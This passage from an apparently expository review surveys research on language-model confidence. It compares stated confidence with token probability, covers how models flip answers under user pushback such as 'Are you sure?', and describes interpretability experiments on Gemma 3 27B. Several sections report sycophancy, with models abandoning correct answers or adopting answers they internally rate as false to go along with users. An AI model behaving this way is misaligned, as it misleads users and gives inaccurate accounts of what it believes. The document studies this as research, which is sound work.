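The model does not blindly copy the letter in its earlier reply, although copying would be the simplest explanation for why it sticks to that letter and gives it a high probability. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes planted the wrong letter in its reply. It changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers, but only 8.8% of its own visible answers, which were all correct. However, the model was certain of the right answer in this task, and a tendency to copy could still matter on questions where it is unsure.

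Another possibility is that the model relies more on text in its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model had to look up the facts in its context rather than recall them. It still changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The paper is inconsistent on whether this effect was as large as in the original experiment or significantly smaller.

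A third test attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The effect vanished, with changes of mind in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks irrationally only to its own answers. However, part of the change may come from the new prompt's warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, since the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own accuracy. An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% could still influence the model strongly, so Gemma wasn't simply ignoring sources of doubtful quality.

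### Answer probability depends on the conversation too

These results complicate any comparison between stated confidence and answer probability. Researchers usually measure answer probability as the model produces its answer, with no earlier answer in the context. They ask for stated confidence afterwards, when the model can see its answer. Suppose seeing the answer raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.90, and the model reports its current probability perfectly. It will state 90%. A researcher who compares this with the original 0.70 will find 20 points of overconfidence and wrongly conclude that the model did not read out its answer probability directly.

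Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability of a fresh choice after inviting the model to reconsider, so the shift may be smaller when a user only asks for confidence. But studies of stated confidence rarely control for this shift, and they differ in whether they tell the model whose answer it is rating. The confidence prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) labels the answer "Your previous answer", while Kumar and colleagues attributed the model's answer to "a language model".

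### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

Presenting an answer as the model's own affects the confidence the model states in it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high", which they converted to numbers.

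They tested six open instruction-tuned models on MMLU and rated all four options of every question in this way. In percentage points, confidence was higher by the following amounts when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
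| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The average row covers the six open models. All the differences are statistically significant, but their size depends heavily on the measure. The effect in Qwen3 30B was the smallest on P(True) and the largest on both stated measures, while in Llama 3.1 70B the stated measures barely changed. The effect does not consistently shrink in larger models. In the larger of the two Qwen models, it was smaller on P(True) but larger on the percentage.

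To get the percentage and the phrase, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every permitted reply by its log-probability, corrected the scores for a bias towards short labels, and took the reply with the highest score. A user would see a freely written reply, which might be different.

The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One told the model to answer the question and then asked how confident it was that "your answer" is correct. The other introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and asked about "the answer". Either change in wording could contribute to the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, with more confidence in the user's answers, but the user never claimed to believe the answer, so the model had no opinion to agree with. Their result is therefore compatible with *BASIL*,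 in which models gave extra weight to a belief the user did express.

The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, the average increase was 19.5 points for P(True), 10.1 for the percentage and 13.5 for the phrase. On MMLU questions without options, the increases were 7.5, 16.5 and 19.6 points, in the same order. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the increase was between 8 and 11 points on all three measures.

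Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested ownership only in instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning causes the effect. They did compare base and tuned versions on ordinary answer-option probabilities. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities was 0.06 before instruction tuning and 0.19 after it. Adding the chat template, which marks the user's text and the assistant's, raised it to 0.22. Instruction tuning evidently caused most of the increase.

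The study proposes that developers present a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for the stated percentage and 0.26 for the verbal phrase. Only one of the four options is correct, so average confidence across them should be 25%, but it was at least 49% when the options were presented as the model's own answers. ECE may have fallen simply because the change lowered these inflated numbers. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

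### Is having given an answer evidence that it is right?

A model that has produced an answer has some reason to think it likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models rely on this implicitly, because a model that favoured another option would have given that one instead. Qwen3 4B gets 73% of MMLU questions right with the chat template. If it could learn nothing from the question, it should have 25% confidence in an arbitrary option and 73% in one it had chosen.

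This also makes one of the study's apparent inconsistencies less serious. When each of the four options appeared in turn as the model's own answer, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. Totals above 100% are not necessarily contradictory, because each prompt contained a different record of what the model had chosen. A model that accepted each record and stated 73% every time would reach 292%. At most one of the four answers was really the model's choice, so much of the MMLU result may come from the model accepting a false record of its choice rather than overrating answers it actually gave.

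The argument is weaker when the model can answer the question again. If the same weights give the same probabilities the second time, the earlier answer adds no information. In practice, the probabilities vary with the prompt. Gemma 3 12B changed about 12% of its hidden answers without receiving any advice, so its first answer carried a little information that the second calculation lacked, and a small rise in confidence would be reasonable.

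A rise of 0.21 in average confidence makes the model overconfident, because showing it its first answers doesn't make more of them correct. The ECE was 0.09 before the rise, so average confidence was at most 0.09 below accuracy. Adding 0.21 would leave it at least 0.12 above. This assumes that the temperature tuned on the first prompt also suits the second. The stable average in the condition without either answer supports that assumption.

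The results without listed options are more relevant to stated confidence, because the models there were apparently rating answers they had generated. Presenting those answers as the model's own raised ECE as well as confidence, by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K and by 0.06 to 0.18 on open-ended MMLU, depending on the measure. On average, then, extra accuracy did not justify the extra confidence. However, the effect on ECE was close to zero for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B on GSM8K.

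Stated confidence may also partly reflect a model's readiness to stand by an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later keep or withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated answer probability did not reliably show this difference. If stated confidence partly reflects commitment, it is less surprising that models state different confidence depending on whose answer they are rating.

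These findings don't settle whether stated confidence comes from direct readout or cue-based reconstruction. The conversation shows whose answer it is, so a model that infers its confidence from cues could use ownership, reasonably or not. But visible ownership also raises answer probability, so direct readout could produce the same effect, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure that probability under their two framings. Direct readout has the most trouble explaining the wrong options in their data that received almost no confidence as the user's answer and up to 60% as the model's. A model would probably have given many of these options a very low answer probability, but the study doesn't report it for individual options.

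### Elaborating on an answer over several turns

Repeating an answer should add no evidence for it, but a model that treats its own text as support might grow more confident as it elaborates. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested for this in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. He asked each model a question, then sent four follow-ups asking it to elaborate or explain its reasoning, without agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. In one control condition, the model answered the question once. In another, it answered the question five times in separate conversations, to measure how much stated confidence varies by chance.

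Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first and fifth turns, although Harshavardhan had predicted a rise. It fell by 0.4 points over the independent repetitions. Both the 3.2-point fall and its difference from the control were statistically significant. Confidence rose by 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini, but neither rise was significant. Almost all the change came from open-ended questions, on which Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6. On factual questions the average change was zero for all three models, but their confidence was already near 100%, which left little room for a rise.

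The evidence is limited. Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions but put only 15 to each model in the multi-turn condition, so the open-ended results rest on five questions per model. It is also unclear how the study measured confidence at all five turns, because it derives confidence from a follow-up asking what the model is most and least confident about, and that follow-up appeared only once per question. The test result for Gemini differs between the abstract and the main text.

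The calibration results are even harder to accept. In the control with separate conversations, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 on the first repetition to 0.005 on the second, and stayed there. Harshavardhan describes this as a natural improvement that elaboration suppresses. But a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it can't improve with practice. The scoring probably changed. A third of the questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer, but the study still scored them as right or wrong. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, its ECE will be about 0.33 when only the open-ended answers count as wrong, and close to zero when they count as right or are excluded.

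Claude's fall in stated confidence doesn't depend on that scoring, but it may have causes other than the model rereading its own text. Two follow-up questions, whether there was anything important to add and what the model was least confident about, invite qualifications. Elaboration can also bring up real difficulties that a short answer left out, in which case lower confidence would be appropriate. An experiment could separate these effects by asking a model the same follow-up questions about an answer attributed to someone else.

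## Pushback in conversation: "Are you sure?" and "That is wrong"

Pushback questions or rejects an answer, whereas a request to elaborate takes no position on it. Models often abandon correct answers when users push back. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants would wrongly admit to mistakes when a user objected. They linked this to training on human preferences, because both people and automated reward models sometimes rated an agreeable wrong reply above a correct one. In the same year, Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, in which models did various classification tasks and were then challenged with questions such as "Are you sure?". The models reversed about 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of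 how models respond to disagreement.

### Answer flipping in newer models

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, review this early work and put a similar test to four newer models. They used 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, in separate conversations, the user asked "Are you sure?", asserted "You are wrong!" or asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100. The table counts the answers that changed after each challenge:

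| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" but only 23% after "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. GPT-5.2's results don't fit the idea that pushback simply lowers a model's confidence until it prefers another answer, because a flat contradiction should then change at least as many correct answers as a mild question. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models learn separate conversational habits for the two remarks. All four models tested date from 2025, and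 newer ones may behave differently.

A high confidence score in Saadat and Nemzer's test does not necessarily mean that a model is well calibrated. They added the stated confidence to the total when an answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong, so a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would score 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Gemini scored 13,795, which they took as a sign of good calibration. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, well above the 6,600 it would have scored by always stating 100, so it must have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right. It was also the model that "Are you sure?" affected most. Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence in a separate conversation from the challenges, so we can't tell whether pushback would have changed the confidence that the models stated.

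Yao and colleagues tested whether, when a user disagrees, models are less likely to change answers they are more certain of. If models treat the disagreement as evidence, they should change answers with a narrow lead over the alternatives more often than answers with a wide one. The researchers replied to each model's answer with "I think the answer is X". OLMo-2, Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct changed their answers about as often whether the lead was narrow or wide, a pattern the researchers call compliance. Qwen2.5 Instruct, by contrast, changed nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

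Instruction-tuned models followed this sentence on 61% to 100% of questions when it came as a reply, and on 12% to 52% when it came with the question. Kumaran and colleagues had found that Gemma 3 12B was less likely to change its answer when its earlier answer was visible, but in their study the opposing opinion came from a third-party adviser, not the user.

Models gave in to a bare "Are you sure?" as soon as they had been through supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference optimization then reduced this behavior in Tülu 3, but in OLMo-2 it grew with each training stage. Human preferences can therefore explain only part of it. Later training is also not always the reason models change answers regardless of their certainty, since the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its answers no matter how large a lead the first answer had.

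The wording of the challenge matters too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that models agreed more when the challenge was more aggressive. This pattern did not hold for GPT-5.2.

To separate argument from social pressure, *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) had models write arguments for wrong options and then used them to challenge correct answers in new conversations. It introduced each argument only as reasoning that supported another choice. Flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2% of answers and single sentences flipped 48.4%, so the quality of the reasoning may matter less than whether it supports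 another option. When a note said that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the flip rate rose in all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This suggests that apparent authorship can make an argument more persuasive to a model even when it opposes the model's current answer.

### Thinking again, stated scores and token probabilities

Flip rates alone don't show how a model's confidence changes. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) compared whether a model kept its answer when asked to reconsider, the confidence it stated, and the token probability of its first answer. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on 187 questions about causation and 250 about whether an argument is logically valid, each with two possible answers.

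They asked the models to reconsider in three ways. The first was "Please think again carefully". The second added that the researchers always ask for a double-check, so that the request would not suggest a mistake. The third used the same wording as the second, but only after the model had stated a confidence score. On the causation questions, the models changed the following shares of their answers:

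| Model | Plain request | Described as routine | Routine, after stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

Mistral almost stopped changing its answers once it had written down a confidence score. The score was then part of the context, and the model may have continued in a way that was consistent with it. Stated confidence can evidently affect a model's later behaviour, as well as being affected by earlier cues.

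The argument questions had the widest gap between stated confidence and behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, yet it changed 88% of them after a plain request to reconsider, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%. It changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones. A user who asks the model to reconsider only when it is wrong would see it correct nearly every mistake, and could easily conclude that it can detect its own mistakes. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler.

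Token probability predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than it predicted the model's stated confidence. The models kept answers with higher token probabilities more often, but after the plain request they still changed many answers with a probability of around 0.9. On the argument questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo always stated a confidence of 100, so their stated confidence could not correlate with token probability.

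The causation results are puzzling because, taken literally, they show lower probabilities for answers with higher stated confidence. For GPT-4o, Pawitan and Holmes give a median probability of 0.9770 for answers with a score of 95 or more and 0.9999 for answers with lower scores. GPT-4 Turbo's medians, 0.9966 and 0.9998, show the same pattern. The paper doesn't comment on the direction, and the figures may be in the wrong order. GPT-4o's two medians differ by about 5.5 in log-odds, which is a large gap whichever order is correct.

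Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. That goes further than the evidence, because a model may change an answer to please the user even if an internal signal still favours the original answer. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores on the causation questions helped predict whether it would keep an answer, but not whether the answer was correct. After stating a score, it kept 72% of the answers it had scored at 95 or more and 39% of the others. Accuracy in those two groups was 72% and 71%. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer more than correctness.

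### Separating the user's stance from the answer the user names

A user who says "I think you're wrong, it's Sydney" both rejects the model's answer and names a replacement. In *Not One Belief*, Tran separates the two and measures how each affects four kinds of confidence. Tran takes new readings after the user's message, which a test of direct readout requires.

Each conversation began with a short factual question. The user then sent one of four main messages:

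- The re-ask told the model to give a short answer again, and to keep its earlier one unless it was certain of a mistake.
- The agreement was "Yes, that's correct", followed by a request to answer again in a short phrase.
- The persuasion message rejected the answer and named a plausible wrong one.
- The correction rejected the answer in the same words and named the right one.

In other versions, the user either named an answer without rejecting the model's earlier one, or rejected the earlier answer without naming another. The first turn was always the same, so differences in outcome come from the second message.

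Three of the measures are familiar: stated confidence, the sequence likelihood of the current answer, and P(True). The fourth is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from a language model's internal activity. Tran took the vectors of numbers in the model's last layer, averaged them over the tokens of the answer and standardised the result to give $\tilde h$. Logistic regression then found the weights $v$ that best predicted whether first-turn answers were correct. The probe's score at turn $t$ is

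$$s_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot\tilde h_t}} .$$

For example, a weighted sum of 1.1 gives a score of 0.75. Tran froze the weights after the first turn and applied them to the second, so a change in the score cannot come from refitting. The probe therefore measures whether an answer's internal representation still resembles those of correct first answers.

The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from TriviaQA. It got 119 right at first and 81 wrong. Stated confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1:

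| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | 55.5% | −0.01 |
| Re-ask | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −0.10 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 56.5% | −0.10 |
| Emphatic agreement | 0 | 2 | 58.5% | −0.06 |
| Rejection only ("I think that's wrong") | 12 | 71 | 30.0% | −0.16 |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% | −0.08 |
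| Rejection and right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −0.15 |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% | −0.14 |
| Rejection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −0.17 |

The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user named. Naming the right answer without any rejection fixed 57 of the 81 errors, nearly as many as the full correction. (In most of the 15 cases where a correction appeared to turn a right answer wrong, the first answer was already an accepted form of the right one, so the apparent loss is a scoring artefact.) The empty challenge overturned 71 of the 119 correct answers and fixed only 12 errors.

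Models were sometimes less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer when the user also rejected the original one. The model gave up 77 correct answers when the user only stated a wrong answer, but 30 when the user also rejected the original. Models in Tran's other tests also tended to follow the answer the user named. In almost all the other combinations of model and dataset, the correction repaired at least four times as many errors as re-asking or agreement.

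Errors that survived one re-ask were hard to correct without naming an answer. Further re-asking had corrected only two of the 81 by the fifth turn, while various ways of supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. Starting a new chat corrected none, but this result is less informative than it looks because Tran used greedy decoding, under which a model should normally give the same answer to the same question.

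When Tran offered the option of abstaining, Qwen abstained on 94% of the persistent errors but also on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. It could tell the two apart to some extent, but it lost many correct answers by abstaining.

### Four measures of the same conversation

The four measures did not move together. Their average changes between the first and second turns were as follows:

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
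|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Persuasion towards a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Correction | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Asking the question again gives the cleanest comparison because few answers changed. Stated confidence fell, while the likelihood of the answers rose on the same turns. The likelihood probably rose because the answer was already in the conversation, and a repeated phrase is easier to predict than a new one.

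Stated confidence and likelihood also moved in opposite directions on some questions, which is evidence against stated confidence being a fixed readout of likelihood. In a pilot run with the re-ask, likelihood rose on 172 of the 200 questions while stated confidence stayed the same or fell. Stated confidence fell on 51 of those 172. It could still be a readout of some other internal signal, especially since repetition affects likelihood for reasons unrelated to truth.

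Stated confidence did not change on 121 questions in that run, so it fell on at most 79. If the average fall across all questions was again about 0.10, confidence must have dropped by an average of at least 0.25 on the questions where it fell. That looks more like an occasional change in how the model replies than a small loss of confidence on every question.

P(True) changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a wrong answer. On the answers that switched from right to wrong under persuasion, it fell by an average of 0.845. Since P(True) lies between 0 and 1, its average on these questions must have been at least 0.845 before persuasion and at most 0.155 afterwards. The model apparently adopted answers that it rated as very probably false. This is strong evidence that, in such cases, the model goes along with the user without being convinced.

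The probe's output rose by 0.38 on errors that the model kept when asked again, and by about as much when the model repeated the error word for word. It also rose by 0.64 on errors that the user corrected. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is true. Tran had also used the questions behind these figures to fit the probe. On new questions, the output still rose for Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and to a lesser extent for Llama 3 8B (0.20), but not reliably for four other models.

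### Why stated confidence falls when the user supplies the right answer

The correction raised accuracy from 59.5% to 84.5%, yet stated confidence fell by 0.15. Tran attributes the falls in Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence to the number of turns, whatever the user says in them. This would explain why even agreement lowers it. Returning to a question may suggest that it is still open, and a model that infers its confidence from the conversation could therefore state less confidence even when its new answer is better.

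But the number of turns can't explain the differences between second messages, because they all come at the same turn. The message "Again, briefly." lowered stated confidence by only 0.01, while the longer re-ask, which mentions the possibility of being wrong, lowered it by 0.10. Naming the right answer lowered it by 0.08, or by 0.15 with a rejection added. Wording that suggests an error therefore seems to account for part of the fall, but it can't explain why confidence also fell after agreement.

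Lower stated confidence could also be reasonable in some of these cases. A model's wrong first answer is evidence that it is unreliable on the question, and the corrected answer comes from a user of unknown accuracy. But the model's stated confidence was already much too low before persuasion, averaging 0.28 when 59% of its answers were right.

Tran reports two checks on alternative explanations. After adjusting for answer length, stated confidence still fell by 0.13. With the word "briefly" removed from the correction, the user's answer still repaired 67 errors, so the word did not cause the change of answers. This second check gives little evidence about the fall in stated confidence.

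### Calibration after persuasion

The choice of measure also determines whether persuasion seems to damage calibration. On the 195 questions with a readable stated confidence at both turns, ECE and AUROC changed as follows after the user argued for a wrong answer:

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
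| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |

ECE and AUROC both improved, but the lower ECE is misleading. Average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so confidence ended slightly further below accuracy on average. ECE could still fall because some overconfident answers became less so. Stated confidence did become better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, though AUROC started not far above chance.

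Likelihood and the probe showed the opposite pattern. Before persuasion, they ranked right answers above wrong ones well, but afterwards only modestly. P(True) kept its ability to rank answers, as one would expect if the model gave low ratings to the wrong answers it had adopted.

### How far these results extend

*Not One Belief* is a single-author preprint, and its main grid covers open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters giving short answers. The consistent fall in stated confidence appeared in all six datasets for Qwen2.5-7B but in no other model family with usable scores. Phi-4's stated confidence rose on all four main messages, and Llama 3's scores clustered so heavily at zero that Tran excluded them. Likelihood still rose after re-asking in three of four other models, and P(True) still barely moved. The evidence that the measures disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence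 that stated confidence moves in any particular direction.

The analysis of the four measures is also exploratory. Before collecting any data, Tran predicted that persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's score. Stated confidence fell instead. Tran also predicted that the probe would forecast correctness after persuasion better than stated confidence would, but the test of this was inconclusive. Later preregistered tests covered persistent errors and retrieved evidence, not changes in the four measures.

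### Likelihood that rises with a wrong answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, had already found that likelihood can mislead after pushback. They asked three open models factual questions, replied with persuasive messages, and calculated ECE separately at each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE of sequence likelihood rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second. Across three datasets, a right answer changed to a wrong one in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which likelihood rose.

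That percentage means that a user who took rising likelihood as reassurance would often be wrong. It doesn't show that rising likelihood is a warning sign, because there is no comparison with conversations in which likelihood fell.

The researchers also measured the probability that the model gave to its later-turn answers after the original question alone, without the conversation. Llama's ECE then barely changed, at 0.076 for the first turn and 0.081 for the second, apparently on the same TriviaQA questions. Much of the miscalibration therefore seems to arise because the conversation makes the new answer easy to predict. The probability measured without the conversation was a better guide to whether the answer was correct, but it is further from the probability that the model used when it gave the answer.

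For stated confidence, Zhang, Li and colleagues found the opposite of what Tran found with the same model and dataset. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA rose from 0.436 to 0.582 after persuasion in their study, but fell from 0.497 to 0.375 in Tran's. The most likely reason is a difference in the model's initial confidence. In Tran's format, the model stated too little confidence on average. If it stated too much in the other study, as models usually do, a loss of accuracy would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The two studies also used different persuasive messages, so the request for confidence may not be the only cause of the difference.

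As a remedy, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose MTCal, a small network that estimates confidence from the language model's last layer. To train it, they group the answers at each turn by likelihood and use each group's accuracy as the target. If only 40% of second-turn answers with likelihoods around 0.9 are right, the network learns to give such answers a confidence of about 0.4. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal reduced second-turn ECE to 0.023. This shows that the last layer carries enough information to correct for the turn. But the network learned to make this correction from labelled answers, and the language model may not use the same information when it states its confidence.

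### Confidence over several rounds of persuasion

If a model's stated confidence falls before it changes its answer, the drop might warn users. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tracked stated confidence over up to four rounds of misleading arguments. They gave six models yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and hate speech. After each round, they asked the question again in a separate prompt kept out of the conversation and read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so they didn't have to guess from a polite reply whether the model had changed its answer.

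Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment, asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. They expected the models to hold firm more often, because people often become more resistant to persuasion after expressing an attitude repeatedly. Instead, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. They defined this measure as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model went from right to wrong by the fourth round.

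This does not establish a general effect, because 12 or more falls in 18 independent comparisons would occur about 12% of the time if asking for confidence were equally likely to raise or lower robustness. But some individual changes were very large. Under the basic arguments, Qwen2.5-7B's robustness on hate speech fell from 61% to 5%, while Mistral 7B's on general facts rose by 36 percentage points. Asking for a score clearly affected these models, and the effect varied by model and task.

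Asking for any additional number might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no condition to test this. The results also differ from those of Pawitan and Holmes, whose models kept their answers more often after stating confidence. In that study, the models gave a single, usually high score before a neutral request to think again. In this experiment, the models had to give a score in every round while the user argued against them, so any doubt they expressed could influence their next reply.

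Among the answers that eventually changed, stated confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell in each round before the switch. Answers that never changed kept high scores, so a fall in stated confidence gave some warning of a change. The published trajectories don't include the answer probabilities, and a steady fall in those could explain the decline in stated confidence.

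## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence

Changing the prompt can separate stated confidence from answer probability, but it can't show when a model forms its confidence or what that confidence is based on. With open models, researchers can test this more directly by looking for a confidence judgment inside the model before it has read any request for one, then altering that internal state and checking whether the stated confidence changes.

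### How researchers read and change internal states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates by adding to it. Attention, a mechanism within each layer, brings in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The last layer's activation at the end of the text determines the next token.

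Linear probes, like the one Tran used, test what information an activation contains. For example, if a probe can predict whether answers to new questions are right, the activation contains that information, though the model may not use it.

Activation steering tests whether information about confidence in a model's activations can affect its output. Researchers subtract the average activation for low-confidence replies from the average for high-confidence replies, then add the difference to the model's activations while it runs. If this difference affects stated confidence, adding it should raise that confidence and subtracting it should lower it.

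In activation patching, researchers corrupt part of the input, copy an activation from an uncorrupted run into the corrupted one, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. In attention blocking, they stop one token from taking in information from another in chosen layers. If the output changes, it depended on that connection.

### Before or after the request

Kumaran and colleagues used all four methods on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They wanted to test their cached account of stated confidence against a just-in-time account, in which the model computes its confidence only when asked, at the end of the prompt.

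Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, and finally "Confidence:". The model chooses a class at the final colon. At the line break, it has processed the answer but not the instruction, so any confidence judgment there can't be a response to the instruction. The token just after the line break served as a control.

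| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts confidence, most at layers 21–25 | Shifts confidence, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching after damaging the answer | Restores 24.3% of confidence at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it after layer 30 | −1.4% at layer 25 |
| Replacing the activation with an average | Partly disrupts the reply, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts the reply after layer 30 | No effect |
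| Swapping in another question's activation | Shifts confidence towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same shift, at later layers | No effect |

The steering direction came from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction should reflect confidence rather than accuracy.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored one activation at a time. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the drop would bring it back to about 0.24. The near-complete recovery at the final colon is less informative because that position produces the reply. The effect at the line break is more interesting because it appeared at earlier layers and before the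 request.

The swap experiment tested whether the activation at the line break carries information specific to confidence. Replacing the line-break activation of a high-confidence question with that of a low-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't consistently shift the rating in either direction. Kumaran and colleagues also matched the questions and answers for length. Given these results, the shift can't come from the content of one particular answer, but it could come from something that low-confidence questions have in common, such as obscure names.

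It is also unclear how automatic the evaluation is. The experiments establish that it forms as the model reads a finished answer, before it reads the request. But the prompt begins with a question "together with an answer you previously provided", which might suggest that an evaluation will follow, and the model originally produced those answers with the confidence instructions already in its context. It is less certain that the same evaluation forms when a model answers an ordinary question with no planned follow-up.

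### How the evaluation reaches the reply

Under the just-in-time account, the final colon would have to attend to the question and answer. Blocking its attention to both changed only about 10% of replies, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of replies, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, at layers 22–28. So information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

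With the longer prompt, blocking the connection between the colon and the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the evaluation passes through some of the more than one hundred tokens between them. When they blocked the connections from the answer to every later token, 70% of replies changed. When they kept only the connection from the answer to the line break, 40% still changed.

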